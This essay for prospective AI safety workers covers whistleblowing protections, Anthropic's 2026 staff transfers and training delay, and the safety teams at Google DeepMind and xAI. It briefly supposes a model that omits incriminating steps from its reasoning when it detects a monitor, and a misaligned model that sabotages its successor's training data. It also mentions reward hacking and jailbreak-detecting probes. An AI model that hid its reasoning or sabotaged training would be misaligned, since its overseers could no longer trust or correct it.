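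On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He blamed an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The suit relies on public nuisance and unfair business practices law. It doesn't decide anything about the dismissals, but it suggests that his office would be interested in a well-documented report.

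U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. As introduced, it would protect current and former employees and contractors who report dangers, weak security or violations of federal law to federal authorities, Congress or others inside the company. It would cover far more people than SB 53 but, like SB 53, it leaves out private evaluators.

### A researcher with an unreleased finding

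Suppose a safety researcher finds that an unreleased model leaves incriminating steps out of its written reasoning when it seems to detect that a monitor is reading it. Her manager wants to wait for more data. She knows someone at an outside evaluator and considers sending them the transcripts.

An Anthropic employee who sends transcripts to METR's embedded team would probably be doing what the company has asked of its staff, as long as the transcripts don't reveal the model's architecture. An OpenAI employee could send them to Apollo's team if she were an approved contact and the finding fell within the agreed assessment. If she weren't an approved contact, Apollo's team would have to tell OpenAI before discussing the finding with her, and couldn't publish it on her word alone. An evaluator without a contract has no right to the transcripts at either company. An employee who sent them anyway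 would probably break her confidentiality agreement, and SB 53 wouldn't protect her, however serious the danger.

Her legally safer options are slower. She can put the finding in writing to someone with the authority to act on it, or use the anonymous line. If she has reasonable cause to believe that the danger is specific and substantial, she can go to the Attorney General, though one odd test result may not meet that standard. She can also talk to a lawyer first, since federal law lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to a lawyer or a government official to report a suspected violation of law.

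If she still wants the evaluator's opinion, she should get permission in an email that specifies what she may send, to whom and through which app. Balesni says he had permission to talk to Greenblatt, and OpenAI fired him anyway. Written permission might not have saved his job, but outsiders could have used it to check his claim.

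## Anthropic's transfer of capability staff to safety work

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic's leadership moved dozens of staff from making the company's models more capable to alignment, security and related work. It also announced that more than 100 others would follow, and put off training the next model. Most employees who want to do more safety work have to persuade a manager or wait for a vacancy, and individual persuasion is unlikely ever to move that many people so quickly. But the same leadership can move them back, and it hasn't said how long they will stay.

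### Why a company that fears AI builds it

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, once wondered whether to work on AI at all, as he recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He came to think that the danger isn't like a roll of the dice with fixed odds, because it depends on what developers and governments choose to do. That view led to the founding of Anthropic. Spelled out, the case for the company has five premises:

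1. Careful development can make the risks of AI very small.
2. Many others can build powerful AI, so it will arrive whether or not Anthropic takes part.
3. A company with leading models can do better safety research, because some dangers appear only in such models, and rivals and governments pay more attention to it.
4. Its good practices spread, and this reduces the risk by more than the company's presence in the race increases it.
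5. If it became clear that nobody could build AI safely, Anthropic would notice and stop.

Amodei calls the spread of good practices a "Race to the Top". Other companies can copy the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and the public can use its risk analyses to oversee the industry. Anthropic also competes for staff, and when candidates accept a job because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If he's right, applicants have some influence on the industry even before they start work.

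Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog *Don't Worry About the Vase*, likes this mechanism. But in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he worries that candidates may name a practice because they think it will help them fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the company they rejected.

Mowshowitz objects mainly to the fourth premise. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that the Race to the Top works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic could set an example from second place. He also thinks that even Anthropic's standards are far too low, so getting other companies to meet those standards wouldn't justify drawing them into a faster race. On the fifth premise, he finds no explanation of why Amodei believes Anthropic could tell if safe development had become impossible.

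RogerDearnaley gave rough numbers for this bet in a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a forum post that quotes part of the essay. The comment supposed that things have an 80% chance of going right if Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly, and perhaps 60% if anyone else does. If Anthropic stops, the chance is 60%. If it continues and has, say, a one-in-three chance of getting there first, the overall chance is about 67%, or 7 percentage points higher.

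But Anthropic's presence might also make every company hurry. If the lost time lowers each company's chance by more than 7 points, the world would be better off without Anthropic. If Anthropic's example makes rivals more careful, the calculation shifts back in its favour. Nobody has measured any of these numbers. The 20-point advantage over rivals matters most, and Anthropic's own staff are badly placed to judge it.

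### The measures of autumn 2026

By September Amodei had decided that investing in safety wasn't enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and that companies had to slow their models' capability gains so that safety work could keep up. In November METR, whose team had started work inside Anthropic after this essay, estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers thought that help from AI explained much of the increase, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI.

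In the second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei described what Anthropic had done about it. Mathur gives the details in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Dozens of technical employees had already moved to projects on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. They came mainly from reinforcement learning, inference and pre-training (the first and largest stage of training). Another 100 or more were to follow, including some of the company's senior technical team leaders.

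Capability staff may be more useful to a safety team than their job titles suggest. Someone who has built reinforcement learning tasks has probably seen a lot of reward hacking. An inference engineer knows which machines hold the model weights while customers use the model, and therefore where a thief would try to steal them.

The moves came with other restrictions, and the table sets out what each one stops.

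| Measure | What stops | What continues | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training delay | Pre-training of the next model, from November to January | Smaller-scale research | When Anthropic is satisfied with its progress on safety and security |
| Waiting period | Use of each new frontier model in capability research | Its use in safety, alignment and security work | After 14 days, though Anthropic may lengthen the wait |
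| Release hold | General release of some newer models | Sales of existing models | When the safeguards against misuse are better |

Anthropic also delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. This probably slows capability work more directly than a delayed launch does, because Anthropic's own researchers are among the heaviest users of its models.

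Much of the new work is on security. Mathur reports that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and begun replacing outside software with its own. Amodei lists protecting "algorithmic secrets" as one aim. Some of the transferred staff will therefore be doing work that a purely commercial company might also want, though probably less urgently.

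Other parts of the programme are harder to explain commercially. Anthropic is improving its reinforcement learning tasks and pre-training data to make its models better aligned. Before using significant new algorithms in training, it is also assessing whether they are safe and whether people could still monitor the resulting model. Balesni wanted something close to this from the whole industry when he was at OpenAI. Here one company is assessing its own algorithms, and METR's access doesn't extend to model architectures.

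### How many people moved

Anthropic had 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, which took the figure from the filing for the company's stock market listing. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, which covers Anthropic's report on its own workforce, puts the technical share at 56%. That makes about 2,970 technical employees to compare with the "more than 100", though the headcount and the percentage may be for slightly different dates.

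A hundred people are then about 3.4% of the technical staff, or 1.9% of all employees. If "dozens" means 50, the two groups together make up about 5% of the technical staff.

The loss to capability work could be much larger than that, since the first group came mostly from three areas. Anthropic hasn't published how many people worked in those areas, but 150 transfers would remove a quarter of the staff if there were 600, or a tenth if there were 1,500. The loss also depends on who left, because a senior team leader who knows how to run a large training job is harder to replace than an average engineer.

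The transfers are small compared with Anthropic's hiring. The company had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and added roughly 210 a month over the next 21 months. If a little over half of the new employees were technical, 100 people is about one month of technical hiring. Anthropic could refill every vacated post by the new year, which would leave the safety teams larger and the capability teams hardly smaller. The larger safety teams would still be worth having, but the transfers would do much less to slow the company down, which is half of what Amodei says he wants.

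In August Anthropic had also moved roughly 150 product engineers. If "dozens" means 50, that is about as many people as the two autumn groups combined. The autumn transfers probably slowed capability work more, because the people who left pre-training had been helping to build the next model, whereas losing product engineers delays new features.

Headcount is also a less informative measure than it used to be. Financial Express reports that by August 2026 the AI agents directed by Anthropic's employees were working about six times as many hours as the employees, and 19 times as many in the research organisations. At that ratio, a hundred researchers direct agents that work as many hours as 1,900 people. If the transferred staff keep their share of compute, safety work gains far more than 100 people's labour. Otherwise, their former colleagues can use that compute to run more agents and make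 up most of the loss. OpenAI described its own shift towards safety that autumn as a share of compute, which may be a better measure than headcount, though it is harder to picture.

Amodei doesn't say how long the transfers will last, how the company chose people for them, or whether those people have a right to return to their old teams. All three affect how valuable the transfers are. Someone lent to a security project for six weeks can fix known flaws but is unlikely to start a research programme. A person who asked to move will probably work with more conviction than one who was told to, and may be less eager to go back. A right of return makes it easier for people to volunteer, but also for the company to reverse the transfers.

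### Whether the delay is real

Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial", since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. But smaller-scale research continues, according to Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026). Improvements that researchers find in December can go into the model that starts training in January, so the company probably loses less than six weeks of progress.

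The most thorough attack on the announcement is Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post by a software developer. It points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough for training to begin. The company had already disclosed the delay on 26 October, listing a postponement of "more than a month" among the risks to investors in its stock market filing. It also kept releasing products during this period, including new versions of two models, Fable and Mythos, on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

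The blogger nevertheless believes that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That risk is a good reason to believe there was a delay, but it doesn't establish the motive. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pre-training a generation of models and would spend the time and computing power on later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that if the pause were a cover for racing ahead, somebody would blow the whistle.

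Relying on a whistleblower is uncomfortable after the dismissals at OpenAI. METR's embedded team is another possible check, because it doesn't need Anthropic's approval to publish. If the team decided to look, and could see the training schedule and the use of the computing clusters, it could report whether a large run began before January and whether the machines stood idle or were used for something else.

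Investors don't seem to have minded. Anthropic's shares closed up almost 16% on the day of the essay, according to WPXI. The Tech Trenches post notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so some of the rise may have had nothing to do with Amodei. Still, the rise offers some reassurance to a company that expects investors to punish every delay.

### What two weeks can do

The 14-day rule addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves without human guidance. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei presents the rule as an experiment and a small first step. He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

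The mathematician Olle Häggström was scathing. He had earlier compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's first essay to a proposal to slow down to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he changed the 50 to 85. He supposed that self-improvement might take six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's model, to run its course, and called even that assumption optimistic. A 14-day wait for each generation would add up to 12 weeks.

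The real slowdown is smaller still, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. Suppose a new model would let them work 20% faster. The work they do in 14 days with the old model would take just under 12 days with the new one, so the wait sets them back a little over two days. A wait of 60 to 90 days would set them back 10 to 15 days. If the new model doubled their speed, the 14-day wait would set them back a week. The rule therefore slows research most when self-improvement is fastest, which is a point in its favour, but two weeks is too short to slow it much.

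The two-week wait could be more useful as time for testing. A secretly misaligned model could sabotage its successor, for instance by tampering with the training data, and the wait lets people look for signs of misalignment before the model helps build its successor. This helps only if they use the time and can extend it when they find something.

The exemption is also a problem because Anthropic can use the new model for alignment, security and safety research from the first day, and it decides for itself which projects count. The history of RLHF shows how broadly "alignment research" can be interpreted. A team that trains a model to follow its instructions more reliably could call the project alignment research, even though it would also produce a better research assistant for everybody else. The rule would be easier to check if Anthropic published a list of the exempt projects or let METR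 classify the doubtful ones.

### From a promise to pause to a decision to delay

Anthropic used to have a stronger rule in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to how dangerous a model's capabilities are. The original version, published in 2023, committed the company to pause training more powerful models if it couldn't meet the safety requirements in time. The condition and the consequence were both in writing, so an employee could point to the policy and ask why training hadn't stopped.

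In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that commitment. The revised policy relies on published safety goals and regular risk reports, and the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. This is a serious argument, and it follows from the second premise of the company's founding case, but it applied just as well in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. Competitors are usually close, so a commitment that lapses when they are has little effect.

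The November delay is in some ways better than the new policy suggests. Anthropic postponed a training run without waiting for rivals to do the same, when by Amodei's account they were only a few months apart. It also acted before any incident forced it to. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) had concluded from the stock market filing a month earlier that the company wouldn't slow frontier development alone, which now looks slightly too pessimistic.

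But this is a decision, not a rule, so an employee can't infer from it what would have to go wrong for Anthropic to postpone the following model too. Amodei seems to recognise that voluntary measures are weak, since he wants legislation that would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Anthropic's policy promised something quite close to this in 2023. A law would also bind Anthropic's competitors, which would remove the reason the company gave for dropping the promise.

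Anthropic's business plan creates the opposite incentive. *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (Rai) quotes an amended version of the filing, in which the company tells investors that using Claude to build the next Claude is "continuously accelerating our pace of development". Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September. Anthropic acknowledged that this feedback loop could pose a considerable safety risk, and said it would manage the risk through its Responsible Scaling Policy and investments in safety techniques. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't close the loop. An investor who believed the filing would expect the 14 days to remain unchanged.

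The founders have some protection from such investors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' profits against the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board, and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Shareholders would therefore find it difficult to force Amodei to send the transferred staff back, and they couldn't stop him if he chose to do so himself.

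### Three people who left

Some of the employees who cared most about safety work left Anthropic while it was moving others into it. Mrinank Sharma, who led a research team on safeguards, resigned in February 2026. In his farewell letter he wrote that he had repeatedly seen, in himself and in the organisation, how constant pressure to set aside what matters most makes it hard to let values govern actions. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, quit in September and warned that AI could kill everyone. Shaya Zarkesh left in December, after Amodei had announced the transfers, and doubts that Anthropic's existence has made the world better.

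Sharma's point should worry an applicant most, because the problem he describes can arise without anyone acting in bad faith. A company can mean what it says about safety and still give way a little each time a rival releases something. Because no single concession looks like a betrayal, staff who joined for the mission may find it hard to say when they should have objected. Sharma might have had in mind something like the change to the Responsible Scaling Policy, which came about two weeks after he left, although he didn't give it as his reason.

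If Coxon is right about the stakes, it is hard to justify building such systems on the present timetable. Amodei agrees that the danger is serious but disagrees about what one company should do. He thinks stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build the technology first and people would lose its benefits. He also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. That promise matters more in light of warnings like Coxon's, and Anthropic hasn't yet said what evidence would lead it to stop.

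Zarkesh's doubt applies to the company's whole justification, which is Amodei's claim that Anthropic can make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be without the company. The strongest case against that claim uses facts Anthropic itself supplies. The company is at the front of the field, it admits that being ahead accelerates everyone, and it tells investors that its pace is still increasing. Its safety techniques would have to reduce the risk enough to offset all of that, as well as the money and talent its success has drawn into the industry. On this view, moving 100 people to safety work repairs a small part of the damage the other 5,200 employees do.

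Amodei answers that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead to do the right thing, and he thinks this record validates the strategy, despite many mistakes. For example, Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Such sacrifices are evidence that the company means what it says, but they don't show that the world is better off. That depends on how fast OpenAI and Google would have moved without Anthropic competing with them, which nobody can observe.

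An applicant can decide about a job without settling the question. Anthropic already exists, so someone who thinks its founding was a mistake could join to work on monitoring without being inconsistent. Zarkesh's argument matters more for capability jobs at the company, because the main justification for those jobs is that Anthropic's success is good for the world.

### Transfers compared with individual effort

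An engineer on the reinforcement learning team who takes up safety projects has to do them in spare hours, under a manager who needs the other work done. The employees Anthropic moved have managers who want the safety work and a January deadline that depends on it. The company also postponed the training run that would otherwise have competed for their time. These changes probably matter as much as the change of team, and an individual can rarely arrange any of them.

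The counterfactual effect is different too. When one engineer chooses to transfer, the training team usually gets permission to hire a replacement, and capability work goes on as before. A company that moves 100 people can decide to leave their posts empty. Anthropic hasn't said whether it has done so, and this is its most important omission.

A company can also handle such a transfer badly. Specialists in making models faster don't become alignment researchers in six weeks, and the existing safety staff have to stop their own work to train them. Some of the transferred staff may see the move as an interruption. If leaders measure success by whether training can start in January, the teams will prefer problems they can finish by then, such as patching software, to the open question of how to tell whether a much more capable model is deceiving them.

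Individuals still matter before and after such a decision. Somebody had to have safety projects ready for 100 new people, and somebody had to persuade the leadership that the old standard of alignment and security was too low for the next model. Amodei doesn't credit anyone by name, but his story about recruitment suggests that he pays attention to what staff and candidates care about. A company that competes this hard for researchers can't easily ignore a few dozen people who would rather work on safety.

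## Safety teams at Google DeepMind and xAI

Anthropic moved its capability staff into safety teams that already existed. A newcomer might prefer a company where almost no one does safety work, because one more person should make a bigger difference there if the company lets them do the work. Comparing Google DeepMind with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, helps test this idea. Google DeepMind's safety researchers have published for years and have an established role in Google's model assessments. Former xAI employees say its safety team had practically ceased to exist by early 2026.

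### The team at Google DeepMind

The AGI Safety and Alignment Team is Google DeepMind's main group working on technical ways to prevent an existential catastrophe from AI. According to *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024), the team had two parts in 2024. AGI Alignment had subteams for subjects such as interpretability, and Frontier Safety worked on severe risks from Google's most capable models. Much of Frontier Safety's work concerned the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's policy on which dangerous abilities to test for and how to respond to them.

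In 2024, Google DeepMind's researchers said their safety team had between 30 and 50 people, depending on where one drew its boundaries. The team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024, nearly doubling in less than two years.

In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar divide the team's work into seven areas but don't give a newer headcount.

| Area | Main question | Use inside Google |
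|---|---|---|
| Agent control and monitorability | Can people or software catch an AI agent doing something harmful? | Monitors on agents that Google runs internally |
| Deep alignment | How does training shape a model's behaviour, and will the effects last in future models? | Projects with the Gemini teams, meant for the product |
| Interpretability | What happens inside a model, and why did it misbehave? | Detectors for misuse of Gemini |
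| Amplified oversight | How can people supervise a system more able than they are? | None described, and much of the work is unpublished |
| Alignment evaluations | Would a model sabotage its developers' work? | Tests on Gemini |
| Frontier safety | Could a model cause severe harm, and which protections does it need? | Risk assessments that inform Google's decisions |
| Causal alignment | What can experiments reveal about an agent's beliefs and goals? | None described, and some of the work is theoretical |

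The team used to avoid Gemini's day-to-day problems, which took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to the dangers of much more advanced AI. Shah and Farquhar now think that current models are probably similar to the ones that will speed up AI research, so progress on Gemini may carry over. They also want to be prepared in case a Gemini model does that research quite soon. A newcomer's findings are therefore more likely to reach the product than in 2024. But more of the work has to suit the product teams, and some of it could also make models more capable, as RLHF did.

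The framework gives the team much of its influence. In a recruitment post, Google DeepMind argued that the team is small by Google's standards but sets an approach to AGI safety that applies across the company. The framework also gives other teams advance notice of what will be needed. Probes, small detectors that look for signs of misuse in a model's internal activity, affect many parts of the software that runs Gemini, and Shah and Farquhar credit the framework with getting people to start on them well before Google needed them. They are describing their own success, and outsiders can't easily check how much the framework changed Google's decisions. Still, a new employee can rely on these arrangements from the first week, whereas someone starting alone at another company would have to negotiate each one.

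### How the team dropped a favourite method

In April 2024, the two main goals of Google DeepMind's interpretability group were to make sparse autoencoders work on larger models and to do more basic research on them. A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of them active at once, in the hope that each feature matches a concept people can understand.

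Nobody has a list of the concepts a model uses, so it was hard to tell how good the features were. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore tried the method on a practical task. They reasoned that if the method would one day help with an ambitious goal like detecting deception, it should already do something useful that simpler tools couldn't.

The task was to detect harmful requests, including some disguised by jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) that weren't in the training data. They compared the autoencoder with a linear probe, a basic classifier trained directly on the model's internal activity. The probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. A detector using one autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training examples. With about 20 features, it could classify requests like those in training but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar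 ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap with the probe.

Smith and colleagues wouldn't have changed direction because of this result alone, but researchers elsewhere had reported similarly disappointing results on other tasks. The group moved most of its effort from sparse autoencoders to other topics. It continued some work on them because they had been good at exposing flaws in the training data, and it later released a new set for outside researchers. Meanwhile, the group helped add probes to Gemini's protections against misuse.

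Rohin Shah and Neel Nanda, who leads the group, were among the eight authors, so the people who set the direction had examined the evidence themselves. No product deadline seems to have forced the decision. That is encouraging for a researcher who mainly wants the work to be useful, but less so for someone hired as an expert on sparse autoencoders, who might have had to change subjects within a year. The group could easily change direction again, because Nanda now wants it to judge its research by measurable tasks tied to concrete safety goals.

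### Late reports and unpublished work

The group published its negative result in detail, but Google is less open with some research. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced stricter vetting of papers, including a six-month delay for work on generative AI that it considered strategic. Some current and former researchers said the company was reluctant to publish findings that competitors could use or that made Gemini look bad. Google DeepMind replied that it was committed to advancing research and that the new rules preserved its teams' ability to publish. A paper showing that Gemini is easier to jailbreak than ChatGPT would be a harder test of the policy than one on the weaknesses of sparse autoencoders, which does Google little harm.

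A second dispute concerned Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google made the model available in March 2025 and published its model card, a summary of its tests and limits, about three weeks later. Critics said the delay broke a transparency promise Google had made at a 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and 60 British parliamentarians repeated the charge in August 2025. Google answered that the first release was experimental, that outside testers had examined the model and that the company was keeping its commitments. Fortune (2025) reported that both Google and OpenAI had released models before publishing the accompanying safety documents.

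By July 2026 Google had published a report assessing Gemini 3 Pro against the Frontier Safety Framework, and the report drew on several of the safety team's own tests. It is less clear how freely the team can publish research papers. Shah and Farquhar list dozens of publications and say the team has advised on more than 70 pieces of outside work in two years. They also say the team hasn't yet published its recent experiments on debate, or most of its work on protections for Gemini. They don't give a reason or mention the vetting rules. Google hasn't necessarily suppressed this work, since some of it may be unfinished and some could help attackers if published.

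### What is left of safety work at xAI

Musk founded xAI in 2023, saying it would be a safer alternative to OpenAI. In February 2025, xAI (2025) released its first safety policy, a draft that applied only to future models it wasn't yet developing. The company planned to update the draft within three months.

In July 2025, before finalizing its draft safety framework, xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report. The company didn't answer when Fortune asked whether one existed. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI and directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, denied that the company had skipped tests for dangerous capabilities. He may well be right, but outsiders can't learn much from tests if the results aren't published.

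xAI's framework dated 20 August (xAI, 2025) was more specific. Before deployment, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and be dishonest less than half the time on a test that pressures models to lie. The limit on dishonesty was very loose, since a model that lied 49% of the time would have passed. The current version (xAI, 2026) covers more kinds of risk, but its passages on deciding whether to accept a risk contain no such numbers and require the risk to be "acceptable". Without a number to show that a model has failed, an employee would have to argue with a manager about what is acceptable.

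These documents contain little about staffing. xAI says it assigns "risk owners" to identified risks, but not how many people work under each owner. The company had a safety team in 2025. Norman Mu, who led it, wrote in a farewell post that the team had produced the first risk framework, the first model cards and several rounds of safety training.

Mu left in February 2026, during a wave of departures. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reported that half of xAI's founders had left by then, including Jimmy Ba, who led research and safety. According to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*, one former employee told The Verge that many colleagues had become disillusioned with Grok's sexual content and the lack of safety standards. Another said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship. Futurism's *Safety Last*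 quotes a source who called safety a "dead org". These sources are few and anonymous, and people who have just left a company in frustration may exaggerate.

Musk said some of the departures were part of a restructuring to speed up execution. He answered criticism about safety by saying it was everyone's job, according to MEXC's *Everyone's job is safety* (2026). Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI's Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) lists the four divisions he announced, none of which is for safety. They cover the Grok chatbot, coding, video and a software business run by AI agents. He told the staff that "what matters is velocity and acceleration."

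Musk's answer is partly right, because engineers shouldn't leave safety to a separate department. But somebody still has to be responsible for running awkward tests that no product team wants to run. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave xAI a failing grade in July.

### The case for ten people

A company like this might still be a good place for the right safety researcher. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research imagines ten employees who worry about misaligned AI at a company that is in a great hurry and doesn't take the problem seriously. He assumes staff there can start projects without much permission, as they can at many startups. But the ten couldn't win a fight with management, so they would have to make it easier for the company to let them carry on than to fire them.

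That limits them to precautions that use few resources and demand almost nothing from anyone else, because the company will remove whatever makes other people's work harder. A technique can be complicated as long as the team handles the complications itself. Shlegeris thinks that ten thoughtful people working this way could substantially reduce the risk, especially if outside researchers prepared techniques for them to use. By the same reasoning, he thinks one more person adds much less at Anthropic, where many others will try to put reasonable precautions in place.

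Shah disagreed in the comments. He wrote that there are "approximately zero useful things" that make nobody's work harder. Even asking a colleague for information takes their time, and he thinks information travels badly by default in any fast-moving organisation of more than a thousand people. He allowed one likely exception, software that reviews a company's internal use of AI after the fact. It would inconvenience a few people, but the company might want some of the same analysis anyway. Another commenter thought Shah was relying too much on his experience at Google, whose production systems are unusually complicated. That's a fair point about a younger company, though the probes in Gemini suggest that useful precautions often involve other people's software.

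They also disagreed about compute. Shlegeris imagined the ten having 3% of the company's total, although their share by headcount would be 1% if the company had a thousand researchers. A commenter who favoured 3% argued that projects such as monitoring are easy to justify to management. Shah guessed 0.3%, because the company would value their work less than other people's. Epoch AI's estimates of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 add up to about $5.8 billion, so 3% would have been $174 million and 0.3% about $17 million. It's hard to imagine executives giving ten people $174 million to work on a problem the executives don't take seriously. But Shah thinks the team could do useful work with the smaller amount, so compute probably isn't the main obstacle.

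The ten would also need access to records of how the company uses its models, and managers who tolerate small delays. If Shah is right that some friction is unavoidable, the ten would need a senior person to back them when a product team complains. Without one, the experiment could backfire. One commenter worried that executives would decide that people who care about misalignment cause trouble, and stop hiring them.

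### Devin Kim's dismissal from xAI

Devin Kim, an engineer xAI hired in 2024, seems to have had some of this support. He rose to lead work on research tools for post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after its initial training. In June 2026 he sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, claiming that xAI had fired him for raising safety concerns. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a Reuters report, says that, by Kim's account, Musk expected proper safety testing but Ba, Kim's supervisor, ignored those instructions.

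Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?* reports Kim's claim that Ba told him "AI will kill us all anyway" and indicated that he would rather release an unsafe model than one that performed badly, until Musk intervened. Kim also alleges that Ba tried to misrepresent measurements of a coding model to avoid an audit that EU rules required. In September 2025 Kim was about to present his safety findings to the company's leaders, but he says Ba called him into an office and fired him first.

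These are one side's allegations. Kim is seeking damages, and he filed the suit days before SpaceX's planned stock market listing. xAI and SpaceX hadn't commented when the reports appeared. If Kim is right, even Musk's support didn't save his job, because Musk could step in only occasionally while Ba managed him every day.

The company's written protections don't seem to have helped either. In its August framework, less than a month before Kim's dismissal, xAI said that employees could anonymously report failures to follow the framework, "with protections from retaliation". That promise may not have covered someone who argued openly with his supervisor.

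Kim's account of Musk is hard to reconcile with the former employees' claim that he saw safety as censorship. They could both be accurate if Musk wanted Grok tested for whether it could help with weapons but disliked limits on what it would say or draw. xAI's record fits that explanation reasonably well. By August 2025 the company had described filters that blocked help with biological and chemical weapons. Yet a few months later, people using Grok to digitally undress others caused a global uproar, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). A small safety group at xAI might therefore have more success with precautions that few customers notice than with ones that change what Grok offers them.

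Regulation could also support such a group. In its 2026 framework, xAI borrows much of its terminology from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and commits to a full risk assessment of its frontier models at least once a year. Whatever Musk thinks of safety departments, someone has to do that assessment, and that person has a good reason to ask for records, compute and other people's time. This looks like the most promising opportunity to do safety work at xAI.

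### Where a newcomer would do more good

Suppose, for illustration, that a precaution at xAI would do five times as much good as the same person could do at Google DeepMind. The xAI job is then the better choice only if they have more than a one in five chance of getting the precaution adopted and keeping it in place. Kim's story and the departures of early 2026 suggest that the chance is lower for most people, though an experienced engineer with allies could reasonably estimate it differently.

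A newcomer is also one person, and Shlegeris's argument is about ten. He accepts that some of the ten would need a degree of hustle and political skill that is unusual among safety researchers. Kim was an early hire with a senior post, and he lasted less than two years. Someone in a first job would have less standing and, after the departures, perhaps no experienced colleague to learn from. (Shlegeris usually advises safety staff against leaving a company that has very few of them, but they already have the access and contacts that a newcomer would have to build.)

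For most newcomers, Google DeepMind is therefore the better choice. xAI makes more sense for someone who can join with several like-minded colleagues, has a senior supporter besides their direct manager, and could cope with being fired. People who choose Google DeepMind may still help xAI, because Google DeepMind's safety team publishes some of its methods, including lessons from building the probes in Gemini. Another company can copy these methods with little effort, but it needs at least a few employees who care enough to install them.

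## How far one employee can shape a job toward safety

Google DeepMind is probably a better choice than xAI for most newcomers, but another option may be better than both. Someone with an offer also has to consider what would happen if they turned it down, because a job with plenty of safety work can still do less good than their next-best option.

### Whether taking the job helps

A job's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happens if a person takes it and what would have happened otherwise. As a sum:

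counterfactual effect = the person's own safety contribution − their replacement's contribution − any extra capability spillover − what the person would have achieved elsewhere

Only spillover beyond what the replacement would have caused counts as extra. The table gives three invented cases, in units where 1.0 is what a good researcher contributes on a safety team.

| Case | Own contribution | Replacement's | Extra spillover | Elsewhere | Result |
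|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety job that someone else would fill | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Safety job that would stay empty | 1.0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | +0.5 |
| Training job with one day a week for safety | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.3 |

In the first case, the applicant is clearly better than the runner-up, but the world gains only the difference of 0.3, and the applicant could have achieved 0.4 elsewhere. In the second, the company can't find anyone else, so the whole contribution counts, and so does all the spillover. In the third, the applicant is a strong engineer who adds slightly more to capabilities in four days than the replacement would in five. The applicant would have to achieve 0.5 in the remaining day to break even.

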